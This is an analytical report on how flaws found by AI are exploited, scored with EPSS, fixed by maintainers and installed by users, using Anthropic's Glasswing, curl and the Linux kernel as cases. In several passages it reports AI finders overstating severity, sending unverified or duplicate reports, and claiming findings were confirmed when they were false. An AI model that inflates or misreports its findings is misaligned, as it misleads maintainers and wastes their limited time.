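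The share of disclosed flaws that are exploited also depends on which products are counted. Heaton (2026), in *Counting vulnerabilities tells you almost nothing about risk*, found evidence of exploitation for 33 of 15,006 flaws in the Linux kernel (0.2%) and for 24 of 284 in FortiOS, the operating system of Fortinet's firewalls (8%). Researchers examine the kernel intensely, and many of its flaws are useful only to someone who already has access to the machine. Outsiders can reach a firewall because it sits at the edge of a network. When the kernel project publishes thousands more vulnerability records, the overall exploited share falls even if firewalls are no safer.

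The share of recent flaws known to be exploited also depends on how long people have been watching for attacks. By Talos's count, attackers had exploited three of Microsoft's 975 flaws from September and one of its 1,415 from October. Talos published the October count on the day Microsoft released the patches, before attackers had time to develop exploits from them.

### Are the flaws AI finds more dangerous?

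Google's study suggests that flaws found by AI allow more serious attacks. Half of the flaws it identified as probably found by AI lead to remote code execution, meaning an attacker can run programs on someone else's machine over a network. Among other flaws, the share was 26%. Google also rates each flaw's risk separately from CVSS.

| Google's risk rating | Probably found by AI | Found by other means |
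|---|---|---|
| Low | 39% | 69% |
| Medium | 58% | 28% |
| Remaining share | 3% | 3% |

The difference is almost entirely between the Low and Medium ratings. If the remaining 3% are the flaws with higher ratings, AI found these no more often than other methods did. This matters because attackers prefer higher-rated flaws. Google rated 75 of the 141 flaws exploited in 2026 as High Risk, up from 28 of 127 in 2025.

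The researchers think the difference largely reflects where people aim AI systems. Research programmes direct them at infrastructure and at the boundaries between ordinary and privileged users, where any flaw is likely to be serious. A human team given the same targets might produce a similar mix. Lbath and colleagues' data support this explanation. Records naming an AI system were rated Critical or High about as often as other records from the same issuers.

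VulnCheck combined Anthropic's disclosures with a list from the Berkeley Vulnerability Research Initiative and found that attackers had used 14 of 1,061 AI-found flaws, or 1.3%. The set included 126 flaws from Anthropic's published ledger that had CVE records, and attackers had used only one of them. The overall exploitation rate is 1.4%, so VulnCheck concludes that AI-found flaws are no more likely to be exploited than others.

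That comparison is weaker than it looks because the 1.4% includes attacks on old flaws, while the 1.3% is a share of one fixed list. Comparing the 1.3% with the 0.6% of new flaws attacked within a month isn't fair either. It would make AI-found flaws seem about twice as likely to be attacked, but some flaws on the list had been public for longer than a month. The 1.3% is also based on only 14 cases. If the list were a random sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.7% to 2.2%.

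Both studies also have trouble identifying AI-found flaws, because CVE records have no standard field for AI discovery and cloud companies often repair such flaws on their own servers without requesting a CVE identifier. Companies advertising their AI systems have more reason to claim credit for impressive flaws than for dull ones, which would make AI finds look more severe than they are. Unlabelled AI finds end up in the comparison group, which hides part of any real difference between the groups.

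Attackers can still exploit a flaw that a defender discovers. Hacktron AI's research agent found a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software. Greig reports that Google saw one group of attackers using the flaw within four days of disclosure and five more within seven. The discovery gave BeyondTrust a chance to fix the flaw, but the company's customers then had only a few days to install the update.

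### How EPSS estimates the chance of an attack

More than half of new vulnerability records are rated High or Critical, so severity alone no longer narrows down what to repair first. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) offers another way to choose by estimating the probability that a flaw will be exploited in the next 30 days. The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), an international association, publishes the scores for free, and Empirical Security trains the model.

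*Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (2023) describes the first version of EPSS as a logistic regression, which adds up weighted characteristics of a vulnerability and converts the sum into a probability. The model fitted into a spreadsheet and predicted exploitation in the first year after publication. It used 16 variables, according to Empirical Security's *Introducing EPSS v4*. CrowdStrike, a security firm, explains that newer versions use boosted decision trees, which combine many small trees of yes-or-no questions. Each new tree corrects errors left by the earlier ones.

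The model's inputs include the vendor, the type of flaw, its age, its description, its severity metrics and any public exploit code. The model learns how much each input matters from past examples with known outcomes. F5 Labs, one of the contributors, says these outcomes are exploitation attempts observed by security companies such as Cisco, Fortinet and GreyNoise. The model then uses current inputs to recalculate every score daily.

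Each flaw receives a probability and a percentile, which are easy to confuse. In GitHub's (2024) example, a flaw with a score of 90.534% at the 95th percentile has a 90.534% chance of being exploited within 30 days and scores higher than 95% of other flaws. Most scores are very low, so a flaw at a high percentile can still have a small chance of exploitation.

EPSS also defines exploitation more broadly than the catalogues do. Empirical Security reports signs of exploitation for about 12,000 flaws each month, while VulnCheck added 495 to its catalogue in half a year. The catalogues record only the first known attack on each flaw, whereas EPSS counts even a ten-year-old flaw again every month someone tries to exploit it. An EPSS score of 10% therefore doesn't mean a 10% chance that the flaw will enter CISA's catalogue.

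### Coverage and efficiency

Two measures show how well a rule for choosing flaws works. Coverage, or recall, is the share of exploited flaws that the rule selects. Efficiency, or precision, is the share of selected flaws that attackers exploit. A rule that selects everything has perfect coverage and very low efficiency.

Roytman and Jacobs (2019), in *Predictive Vulnerability Scoring System*, found that fixing every flaw with a CVSS score of at least 7 gave 45–65% coverage and 5–7% efficiency. Tenable's *EPSS Shows Strong Performance in Predicting Exploits* reports EPSS results from a 2024 study by FIRST and the Cyentia Institute. The last two columns below apply these percentages to an invented group of flaws, 100 of which attackers exploit.

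| Rule | Coverage | Efficiency | Exploited flaws fixed | All flaws fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVSS of 7 or more | 45–65% | 5–7% | 45–65 | About 640–1,300 |
| EPSS of 0.6 or more | About 60% | 80% | 60 | 75 |
| EPSS of 0.1 or more | 80% | 50% | 80 | 160 |

The CVSS and EPSS results come from different years and different exploitation data, so the exact ratio between them means little, but EPSS still saves a lot of work. Lowering the EPSS threshold from 0.6 to 0.1 fixes 20 more exploited flaws but requires 85 more repairs, and it still leaves 20 exploited flaws unfixed.

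These results are for an older version of EPSS. Version 5 replaced version 4 on 15 June 2026 and scores every published CVE, more than 318,000 in total. Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* reports that on data from 4 May, version 5 scored 0.633 and version 4 scored 0.514 on a measure that rewards ranking exploited flaws above the rest. A random ranking would score about 0.025 and a perfect one 1. The table omits version 5 because the announcement doesn't give its coverage or efficiency.

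A new model can also disrupt a repair policy. Empirical Security's *EPSS*, an analysis of the change from version 3 to version 4, shows that scores shifted after the team added thousands of flaws used in malware and ransomware. A company that repairs every flaw scored above 0.1 may then have a different list to repair, even though attackers have done nothing new. A sudden change in average scores in June 2026 is therefore poor evidence that attacks changed.

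### What the scores imply for a growing number of flaws

EPSS can also estimate how many flaws in a group attackers will exploit, because the expected number is the sum of the individual probabilities. This requires the scores to be calibrated, meaning that attackers exploit about 3 in 1,000 flaws with a score of 0.3%, half of those with a score of 50%, and so on. If 10,000 flaws have calibrated scores with a mean of 0.3%, the expected number exploited within 30 days is 10,000 × 0.003 = 30, although the scores don't identify which 30.

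Now suppose AI systems find another 10,000 flaws with a mean score of 0.1%. Disclosures double, but the expected number of exploited flaws rises by only a third, from 30 to 40, so the exploited share falls from 0.3% to 0.2%. Rosendahl's figures for 2026 roughly follow this pattern.

The same calculation can help test whether attackers' behavior has changed. If attacks on different flaws were independent, the number of flaws attacked in the first example would usually fall between about 20 and 40. The actual range is wider because attackers often take up several related flaws at once. Even so, a count of 60 month after month would suggest that attackers had become more active than the model predicts. This test requires saving the scores at the start of each month, because EPSS raises them once attacks are reported.

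### Where the predictions are weak

A flaw's EPSS score is least informative in the first days after disclosure, when a deployer most needs it. The description may be short, nobody may have published an exploit, and no sensor has had time to record an attempt. EPSS scores only published CVEs, so for zero-days the score usually comes too late.

EPSS also learns only from observed attacks. Honeypots detect almost no attacks on operating systems, so attackers can exploit an operating system flaw for a long time without producing a training example. If no contributor observes an attack on a flaw, the evaluation counts the flaw as unexploited and a low score for it as a success. Coverage therefore measures performance only on flaws with observed attacks.

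The model's accuracy depends on future attackers behaving much like past ones. For example, it scores a flaw as riskier when exploit code is public. If attackers can have an AI system write a private exploit from a patch, public code will precede fewer attacks, and scores will be too low until the training data includes enough new examples. AI could also make it worthwhile to attack rarely used software, for which the training data has few examples of exploitation.

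Outsiders cannot easily check how large these errors are. CERT/CC criticized EPSS as opaque and pointed out that its contributors could stop donating data or start charging for it. Empirical Security itself writes in *Empirical Foundation* that EPSS lacks real-time observations of exploitation, though the company sells a product that includes them.

### NIST's estimate of past exploitation

EPSS predicts whether a flaw will be exploited in the next 30 days, but doesn't measure whether anyone has already exploited it. *Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities* (Mell and Spring, 2025), a paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), proposes a metric for past exploitation. According to Greenbone, a maker of vulnerability scanners, the metric combines a flaw's past EPSS scores.

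In its simplest form, the calculation treats each 30-day period as a separate chance of an attack. If the scores at the start of *n* periods were *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, the probability of at least one attack is

1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*ₙ).

A flaw with a score of 0.3% in each of 12 periods has a 3.5% chance of having been exploited, because 1 − 0.997¹² ≈ 0.035. Among 10,000 such flaws, about 350 would be expected to have been exploited. A catalogue that listed only 100 of the 10,000 would probably be missing many exploited flaws. Mell and Spring propose using the metric to measure how complete the KEV catalogues are, and to correct some EPSS scores that they know to be wrong.

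The result depends heavily on whether the periods are separate chances. If attackers use 30 of the 10,000 flaws each month and always choose the same 30, only 30 have been exploited after a year, rather than 350. The formula would give the correct count if those 30 flaws had scores near 100% and the rest near zero, but it fails when EPSS scores don't distinguish them from the rest. Mell and Spring say that measuring the metric's performance will require data from industry.

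## How quickly maintainers fix what AI reports

Vendors take about as long to fix a reported flaw as they did ten years ago. Yet maintainers have fixed only about one in eight of the flaws Anthropic has reported to open-source projects. Both can be true because the median time-to-fix includes only fixed flaws. A project can fix a few flaws within days, leave hundreds open and still have a short median time.

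### How long fixed reports took

The Zero Day Initiative reports flaws to vendors and gives them 120 days to release a fix. Lbath and colleagues sampled 1,417 of the initiative's 14,738 advisories and measured the time from report to release for the fixed cases. The median was between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. In the latest quarter it was 148 days, the highest in the series, but the data for that quarter cover only six weeks and 28 cases.

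None of the sampled advisories credits an AI system, so the series can't show how quickly vendors fix flaws that AI found. It is better suited to testing whether the surge in new reports has delayed fixes for ordinary ones. Until autumn 2026 those fixes had not slowed, at least among the reports that vendors fixed.

Google's Chrome team fixed reports from outsiders in a median of 50 days from 2020 to 2023, 44 days in 2025 and 36 to 45 days in 2026. Reports that name an AI system as the finder took 16 to 26 days. These reports may be fixed faster because they contain better evidence or because they concern more urgent flaws, but the medians can't be used to tell which.

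Suppose a project receives ten reports and fixes four of them, after 5, 10, 20 and 30 days. The other six are still open after 200 days. The median for fixed reports is 15 days, while the median for all ten is unknown but above 200. If the team fixes the remaining six, the median for fixed reports rises from 15 days to more than 200, although the project has become safer. The Zero Day Initiative's 148-day figure could therefore mean that vendors are falling behind or that they are clearing old reports.

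Average patch times are most misleading when a reporting programme is new. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from May, gives an average of two weeks to patch a severe flaw found by Claude Mythos Preview. By then, maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 high- or critical-severity flaws that Anthropic had reported. The average can only include patched flaws, and Anthropic had sent most of its reports within the previous two months, so the average could include few slow repairs.

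### What share of reports maintainers fix

Lbath and colleagues also collected report and fix counts from several programmes. OSS-Fuzz, a Google service, automatically tests open-source projects with unusual inputs, and syzbot does the same for the Linux kernel. Both predate AI discovery, as do the Project Zero figures. Big Sleep is Google's AI agent for finding flaws, FuzzingBrain and XBOW are other AI systems, and Patch the Planet is run by the security firm Trail of Bits.

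| Programme | How reports reach the maintainer | Reported | Fixed | Share | Period |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz | As part of the project's own workflow | 23,907 | 16,952 | 71% | Within 90 days |
| Project Zero | Selected reports | 376 | 351 | 93% | 2019–2021, counted in February 2022 |
| Big Sleep | Selected reports | 87 | 82 | 94% | Up to October 2026 |
| FuzzingBrain | Selected reports | 62 | 36 | 58% | Up to February 2026 |
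| syzbot | In bulk | 8,387 | 2,168 | 26% | Within 90 days |
| Patch the Planet | In bulk | 2,118 | 506 | 24% | Up to November 2026 |
| Anthropic, reviewed by a security firm | In bulk | 1,871 | 464 | 25% | Up to November 2026 |
| Anthropic, sent directly | In bulk | 3,216 | 165 | 5% | Up to November 2026 |
| XBOW | In bulk, through the bounty platform HackerOne | 1,060 | 130 | 12% | Up to June 2025 |

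The low share for syzbot shows that maintainers left most bulk reports unfixed for months even before AI. But the programmes differ in too many other ways for the table to show that Anthropic would reach 94% by reporting the way Big Sleep does.

The reports differ in age. Every OSS-Fuzz and syzbot report had 90 days to receive a fix, but Anthropic's totals include reports made just days before the count. Anthropic's public list had about 2,300 reported flaws in late August and 5,083 on 2 November. If the August list was complete, more than half of the reports were less than ten weeks old at the November count.

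Many of the direct reports may also be invalid, which would lower the share that gets fixed. If only a quarter of the 3,216 direct reports were valid, the 165 fixes would be about 20% of the valid ones. Invalid reports don't explain every low fix rate, though. Companies on HackerOne judged 72% of the 886 XBOW reports they had closed to be genuine, but had fixed only 12% of all the XBOW reports they received.

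The share of reported flaws that get fixed also depends on severity and staffing. Maintainers have good reason to fix critical flaws before minor ones, so a programme that reports only its most severe findings will have a higher share fixed. Some recipients are companies with security teams, and others are volunteers who work on the project in the evening.

### Following Anthropic's numbers from May to November

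Anthropic (2026) publishes its totals on a dashboard. Its models produce candidates, which are suspected flaws that nobody has checked. Six outside security firms reproduce some of them and write reports on the real ones. Anthropic sends other findings directly to maintainers without that check, including to those who ask for them.

A separate ledger lists each finding that Anthropic has reported or plans to report. At first, an entry shows little more than a hash, a code computed from the finding's details. Outsiders can use the hash later to check that Anthropic hasn't altered those details. Anthropic reveals the project and the type of flaw when the disclosure period ends.

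| | 22 May 2026 | 26 August 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | About 2,300, from the ledger | 5,087 |
| "Patched" on the dashboard | 97 | 421 | 629 |
| "Fixed" in the ledger | 27 | 202 | 217 |

The May totals come from a message on Openwall's oss-security mailing list (Openwall, 2026). At that time, maintainers had patched 97 flaws, 75 of them severe, while the ledger listed 27 as fixed. In June, Schneier (2026) complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that almost none of the flaws had a patch and that Anthropic was withholding the details needed to judge its data.

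Anthropic said the number was low because most reports were still within their 90 days, it had probably missed some patches released without an advisory, and maintainers were overloaded. By November, the number of patches had risen more than sixfold, to 629. But even if all of them were for the 1,596 flaws reported by 22 May, about 60% of those reports would have had no patch after more than five months. Some of the reports were invalid or duplicates, so 60% is not the share of real flaws left open.

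### VulnCheck's criticism

VulnCheck, which has reviewed the ledger repeatedly, calculates in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) that Anthropic added almost 12,000 findings but only 15 fixes between September and November. KIberblick, a German technology site, checked the criticism against the dashboard in *Glasswing* (2026) and found the numbers correct but some of the interpretation wrong.

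The 15 fixes are flaws newly marked "fixed" in the ledger. Over the same ten weeks, the dashboard's patch total rose by 208. Anthropic adds a flaw to that total once maintainers have released a fix after its report, whether or not they replied. VulnCheck itself had traced 442 CVE records to Anthropic by 9 November. This also suggests that 217 is too low a count of fixes, because a published CVE record usually comes with a fix.

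It is unclear why the ledger is so far behind. Anthropic's policy of waiting about 45 days after a patch before publishing full details would explain some delay. Under that policy, though, the 421 patches from August should have appeared as fixed by about 10 October, and the ledger still listed only 217 as fixed in November. Garrity (2026) pointed out the mismatch in September in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, and that part of the criticism stands. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines "patched upstream" but has no entry for "fixed".

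The choice of denominator changes the result even more:

| Calculation, 2 November 2026 | Share |
|---|---|
| "Fixed" in the ledger ÷ all candidates | 0.6% |
| "Patched" on the dashboard ÷ all candidates | 1.7% |
| "Patched" on the dashboard ÷ all reported flaws | 12% |
| Patched flaws ÷ reported flaws, firm-reviewed only | 25% |

VulnCheck emphasises the smallest of these figures. That figure compares fixes with all findings, most of which no maintainer has received, so it is weak evidence of how quickly maintainers work. It does show how few of Anthropic's candidates have been fixed.

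VulnCheck also doubts Anthropic's claim that 94.2% of its findings are real, because the ledger contains so many duplicates and withdrawn entries. The 94.2% covers only the 6,376 findings that outside firms have reviewed, or 17% of all candidates. It also counts duplicates as real, along with real bugs that a maintainer decides not to fix. The rate can therefore be high even if many findings are duplicates, and it doesn't mean maintainers would accept 94% of the reports.

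Maintainers had already patched 18 of the revealed flaws before Anthropic reported them, which supports Garrity's earlier warning that other people would find the same flaws while Anthropic's findings waited. This is better evidence than the roughly 1,650 duplicates that VulnCheck treats as confirmation, because "duplicate" in Anthropic's ledger means that two of its own findings turned out to be the same bug.

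Anthropic discovered that many of the findings it had reported were duplicates and removed them from its November totals, which explains why it cited nearly 5,000 direct reports in October but counted 3,225 in November. The duplicates still made work for maintainers.

Claude also tends to overrate severity. According to Garrity, among ledger findings that both Claude and the maintainers rated, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Maintainers who trust Claude's ratings could fix minor flaws before serious ones.

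Both critics have a commercial interest. VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, and KIberblick runs its own small AI search for flaws. KIberblick has checked and reported 120 flaws in 15 projects, and says maintainers have fixed 80% of those flaws.

### Why faster discovery lengthens the queue

The number of open reports changes by simple bookkeeping:

open reports at the end of a month = open reports at the start + reports received − reports closed.

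A report closes when the maintainer fixes the flaw or rejects the report. Suppose a project has 20 open reports, receives 10 a month and closes 10, so the queue stays at 20. If AI raises the number received to 30 a month and the team works harder and closes 15, the queue grows by 15 a month and reaches 200 after a year, even though the team closes more reports than before. If the team always takes the newest reports first, its median time-to-fix may not change.

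From 22 May to 2 November, the number of flaws Anthropic had reported grew by about 21 a day and the number patched by about 3. Reported flaws without a patch rose from 1,499 to 4,458. At that patching rate, maintainers would need almost four years to patch them all, even if Anthropic stopped reporting. The actual time is probably shorter, because maintainers will reject many direct reports, and the dashboard total for patches doesn't include rejections.

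Reports also queue up before they reach maintainers. In *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, Garrity (2026) estimated in June that Anthropic, at its pace so far, would need about 2.4 years to send out its 23,019 candidate vulnerabilities. By November it had almost 15,000 more. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) identifies human review as the bottleneck. Reviewers had checked about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidates by early October.

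The service announced there, OSS Scanner, lets maintainers request free scans of their projects. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026), it sends the results without human review. That shortens Anthropic's queue by moving the checking to maintainers, though only to those who requested a scan.

### What changed for curl and the Linux kernel

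The project behind curl, a widely used program for transferring data, has received both good and bad AI reports. Lbath and colleagues found that only about 5% of the security reports the project received in 2025 described a real vulnerability. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, ended payments for reports in January 2026 to remove the incentive to submit junk.

According to Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports*, curl also left HackerOne for GitHub and email, but returned a month later because these worked less well. By April, Stenberg no longer considered junk reports a problem. The project was receiving more and better reports, and a larger share were confirmed vulnerabilities than in 2024. Ending the payments may have helped, but AI models were also improving over the same months, so it's unclear how much each contributed.

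Better reports can mean more work, because valid reports take longer to handle than invalid ones. Suppose a maintainer has 40 hours a month, rejects an invalid report in 2 hours and needs 10 hours to check, fix and release a valid one. Twelve reports take all 40 hours if two are valid, and 88 hours if eight are. Stenberg expected the new reports to worsen maintainers' overload for this reason.

Report quality still varies with the source. In May, Stenberg spent hours on five supposedly confirmed findings from Mythos Preview. Three were false, one was an ordinary bug and one was a low-severity vulnerability. In November, after receiving 45 reports from Anthropic, curl published 34 of them. It had decided that 19 were not vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low-severity vulnerabilities and not yet assessed nine. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault,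 2026) links such results to Anthropic's move to unverified reports.

The volume of reports has changed how curl handles disclosure. Since 26 October 2026, the project has required researchers to report low- and medium-severity flaws as public GitHub issues, according to KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026). Researchers still report high and critical flaws privately. More than 90% of submissions in recent years were below high severity, so most reports are now public and anyone can help assess and fix them. Attackers can read them too, which Stenberg accepts for minor flaws.

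Duplicate reports are a major problem for the Linux kernel. In May 2026 its creator, Linus Torvalds, called the private security list "almost entirely unmanageable" because different people were finding the same flaws with the same tools. He asked people reporting bugs to add a patch and some understanding of their own. The kernel project has asked them to treat AI-found bugs as already public for the same reason, since people who report privately can't see that someone else reported the flaw first.

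GitHub kept its bounty programme but now requires a working demonstration of the flaw and its effect. Lbath and colleagues found no measurement of whether such requirements help. The requirements move checking from the recipient to the finder, but they may also discourage people who found something real and can't prove it. According to Shubham Shah, an experienced researcher, organizations also now take far longer to review legitimate reports, and Shah may stop sending high-quality work to some programmes.

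### Money and people for checking

CNCF, the foundation that hosts the server software Kubernetes and many other open-source projects, writes that evaluating a single report can take hours or days. A report may describe real behavior that isn't a vulnerability, for example because the attacker would already need full control of the machine. Kubernetes has a more developed process than most projects, but it still had many reports waiting for assessment and was starting to run short of capacity for fixes and releases.

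CNCF asks companies to pay for professional triage (sorting and checking reports) and to give expert employees time for open-source work. Anthropic pays outside firms to review findings and supports Alpha-Omega, an Open Source Security Foundation project that helps maintainers process reports. Several maintainers also asked Anthropic to slow down its reporting.

A cost model shows why help with checking could matter more than further discovery. Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026), in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, separate the cost of finding candidates (*G*) from the costs of checking them (*V*), preparing a fix (*R*), and maintainer review and release (*T*). If *N* candidates include a share *π* of real vulnerabilities, the cost per accepted fix is

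(*G* + *V* + *R* + *T*) / (*N* × *π*).

In an example with invented numbers, AI finds 100 candidate flaws for a total of $1,000, and half of them are real. People who cost $100 an hour spend 2 hours checking each candidate, for a total of $20,000. They then spend 8 hours preparing, reviewing and releasing a fix for each real flaw, for a total of $40,000. Each fix therefore costs $1,220. Making discovery free would reduce that by only $20, whereas halving the checking time would reduce it by $200. The result holds whenever human work makes up most of the cost.

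Maintainers fixed 25% of the Anthropic reports that paid firms had reviewed and 5% of those sent directly. This is the closest thing to a measured effect of paid review. The age of the reports doesn't seem to explain the gap, since about three quarters of the firm-reviewed reports and two thirds of the direct ones date from after 22 May. But the firms remove false findings and put the severe ones first, which would raise the share fixed even if their reports did nothing to speed up repairs. Measuring the effect would require randomly assigning similar findings to the two routes.

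Lbath and colleagues recommend that funders prioritise paying for review and patches over paying for more findings, but they call this an untested deduction. Patches may help even when a programme reports in bulk, as maintainers merged 69% of the patches that Patch the Planet submitted.

### Vendors that scan their own code

Mozilla, Microsoft and Google's Chrome team used AI on their own products and shipped fixes at many times their earlier rate, according to Lbath and colleagues. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws that Mythos Preview had found in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as an older Claude model had found in Firefox 148. Pesoli and colleagues report that 180 of the 271 were highly severe, and that Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs from all sources in April 2026.

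Public code doesn't explain the low fix rates elsewhere, because Firefox and most of Chrome's code are also open source. Mozilla has paid staff who know the code and may change and release it. It also connected the AI system to its existing process for removing duplicates, assigning bugs, testing patches and shipping them. An outside finder who emails a volunteer has no such staff or process.

Anthropic gives a similar explanation for its business customers, who used a Claude model to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, mostly in their own code. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reports an even larger number for Anthropic's own systems. Both figures count fixes but leave out the flaws that remain, so they can't be converted to a share and compared with the 5% or 25% for reports sent to outside maintainers.

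## How quickly released fixes are installed in open-source software

In 2025, organizations fully fixed only 26% of the known exploited flaws on their systems, down from 38% a year earlier, according to Verizon's *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026), a digest of its annual Data Breach Investigations Report. Java projects that adopted the fixed version of an open-source component took a median of 86 days after its release to do so, and many others may never have adopted it.

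These delays depend on thousands of developers and administrators, some of whom don't know that they use the component, so maintainers can't shorten the delays by working faster.

### How researchers measure adoption

To draw a patch adoption curve, researchers take a group of installations that were vulnerable when the fix came out and repeatedly check how many run the fixed version. The data usually come from one of four sources.

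| Source | What researchers count | What they miss |
|---|---|---|
| Internet scans | Servers that report a fixed version when contacted | Internal machines, servers that hide their version |
| Company inventories | Flaws that security software finds on an organization's machines | Organizations without such software, machines it doesn't cover |
| Dependency files | Projects whose files list the fixed version | Private projects, and whether anyone has deployed the new version |
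| Download logs | Downloads of each version from a package registry | Whether anyone runs the download; one build server may fetch the same old version hundreds of times |

A recent case shows how hard scans are to interpret. On 21 October 2026, the PHP project released fixes for two critical flaws, known together as PHP2Shell. Researchers had used AI to help build working exploits for them. Because PHP runs on about 70% of websites (Whittaker, 2026, *PHP had a rough week for security*), several companies tracked the installation of the fixes.

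EconoTimes' *Bitsight Finds China Patched Fewer PHP Hosts Than the U.S.* (2026) reports that the security firm Bitsight rechecked 9.47 million hosts it had earlier seen running vulnerable versions of PHP. By 27 October, six days after the fix was released, 26.2% of those in the United States ran a fixed version, compared with 3.8% in China.

Many of the remaining owners had no simple update to install. Modat's *Leaked Critical PHP Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that a scan the day before the release found 4.4 million PHP services on the internet. About 79% of those with a known version ran a branch the PHP project no longer supports. Censys' *PHP2Shell Exposure Tracker* confirms that branches 8.1 and older receive no official fix. Owners running those branches have to move to a newer branch, which can break a website written for the old one.

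An American installation rate of 26.2% after six days seems surprisingly high if only 21% of services could install the fix directly. Some owners may have switched branches to get it, but the two firms also looked at different groups. Bitsight tracked more than twice as many hosts as the number of services Modat found.

Relying on version numbers causes further errors. Cran (2026), in *PHP2Shell CVE-2026-109618 CVE-2026-109619*, corrected a first count that missed services on older branches because of how the search engine Shodan matches short version numbers. Linux distributors also often add a fix to an old version without changing the number that a server reports, so a scan can count a repaired server as vulnerable. The timing is also approximate, because Censys counts a service as patched on the day a scan first detects a fixed version, although the update happened at some point since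 the previous scan.

### What company inventories show

Inventories also cover machines that outsiders can't reach. Verizon's figures come from inventory data and concern flaws in CISA's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities. A flaw counts as fully remediated only when the organization has patched every affected machine. In 2025, organizations fully remediated 26% of the flaws, patched some machines for 58%, and left 16% entirely unpatched.

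In Verizon's data, the median time to fully fix a flaw in the catalogue rose from 32 days to 43, and the median organization had about 50% more of these flaws to fix than the year before. The data end in November 2025, before the 2026 surge in disclosures, so they show how defenders were doing before most AI-found flaws reached them. The catalogue covers commercial products as well as open source, and these figures don't separate the two.

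The security company Qualys gave Verizon more than a billion records for an adoption curve. An instance is one flaw on one machine. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) gives the following Qualys results, except for the 2022 percentage and the 2024 number of open instances, which are calculated from the others.

| Year | Instances | Open after 28 days | Share open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 68.7 million | 31 million | 45% |
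| 2024 | 295.8 million | About 80 million | 27% |
| 2025 | 527.3 million | 184 million | 35% |

Organizations still closed vulnerability instances faster in 2025 than in 2022, but almost six times as many remained open after four weeks. If current trends continue, about 9% of the 2025 instances, or 47 million, seem unlikely ever to be closed.

Abbasi also reports that the median time from detecting an instance to closing it stayed at 9 days. This is compatible with Verizon's median of 43 days, which measures the time until a company has patched every instance. A company with 100 affected servers may patch 60 of them within 9 days and the last one on day 43. The 9-day median also presumably excludes instances that are still open, since more than a third were open after four weeks.

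It isn't entirely clear which day the curve starts from. Abbasi counts from the day CISA listed the flaw, while Verizon's report describes the first week as the week after detection. Neither is the day the fix came out, so the curve doesn't directly measure how long users take to install a new release.

Abbasi concludes that the volume of flaws has outgrown what people can patch by hand, and recommends automated repair, which Qualys sells. But the number of instances exaggerates the growth in work. Installing one update with five fixes on 1,000 machines closes 5,000 instances. The security training organization SANS points out that a company still owns the same number of Microsoft products, and that patching one shouldn't take much longer when the update fixes more flaws. Still, bundling fixes into one update doesn't explain why the share of flaws fixed on every machine fell by almost a third.

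Slow installation also predates AI vulnerability discovery. Lbath and colleagues cite earlier research finding that patches for client software could take more than six months to reach 90% of enterprise machines. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) cites a UK government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks.

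### How much exposure a slow curve causes

A simple model shows how installation speed and attack speed combine. Suppose the share of unpatched machines halves every *h* days after the fix comes out. After *t* days the share is 2^(−*t*/*h*). If attacks start on day *a* and continue, adding up the unpatched share from that day on gives the exposure per installation:

(*h* / ln 2) × 2^(−*a*/*h*) machine-days.

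A machine-day is one machine left unpatched for one day while attacks are under way. With *h* = 30 and *a* = 5, the exposure is 38.6 machine-days per installation, or 38,600 for 1,000 machines.

The model assumes that everyone eventually installs the fix. If instead 9% of machines never get it, as in the Qualys data, and the other 91% follow the same curve, each never-patched machine is exposed for 360 days over the first year. This adds 0.09 × 360 = 32.4 machine-days to the average.

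| Case | *h* | *a* | Everyone patches eventually | 9% never patch, first year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 30 | 5 | 38.6 | 67.5 |
| Attacks start at once | 30 | 0 | 43.3 | 72.2 |
| Installation twice as fast | 15 | 5 | 17.2 | 48.0 |

If everyone patches eventually, attackers starting five days sooner raises exposure by only 12%, while doubling the speed of installation cuts exposure by 55%. With neglected machines included, doubling the speed cuts exposure by 29%. Patching the last machines can therefore matter about as much as speeding up the rest.

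Real curves have longer tails than the simple model. A curve that halves at a constant rate and has 35% of instances open on day 28 would have about 2% open on day 100, but the Qualys curve levels off at 9%. The 832 Maven vulnerabilities that Hasan and colleagues studied show the same pattern. Under constant halving, the mean delay would be 1.44 times the median. The median delay from release to adoption was 86 days across the whole sample, but the mean was about 329 days in the largest group, silent fixes released before disclosure. Part of the difference may come from comparing one group with the whole sample, but a minority of projects that adopt fixes very late must account for much of it.

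A machine can also be exposed without being broken into, because attackers don't try every machine every day and other defences stop some of their attempts. Nine days after the PHP fixes, Whittaker wrote that a wave of mass website hacks had been largely averted, although most of the hosts in Bitsight's scan had still been running vulnerable versions a few days earlier.

### A fix moving through a dependency chain

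Administrators can see and update server software such as PHP directly, but a fix for a small library often has to go through other software first. Suppose an online shop runs an application built with a web framework, and the framework includes a library with a flaw. After the library's fix is released, the framework's developers have to include it in a new version, and the application's developers have to update to that version, before the shop's administrators can deploy the fix.

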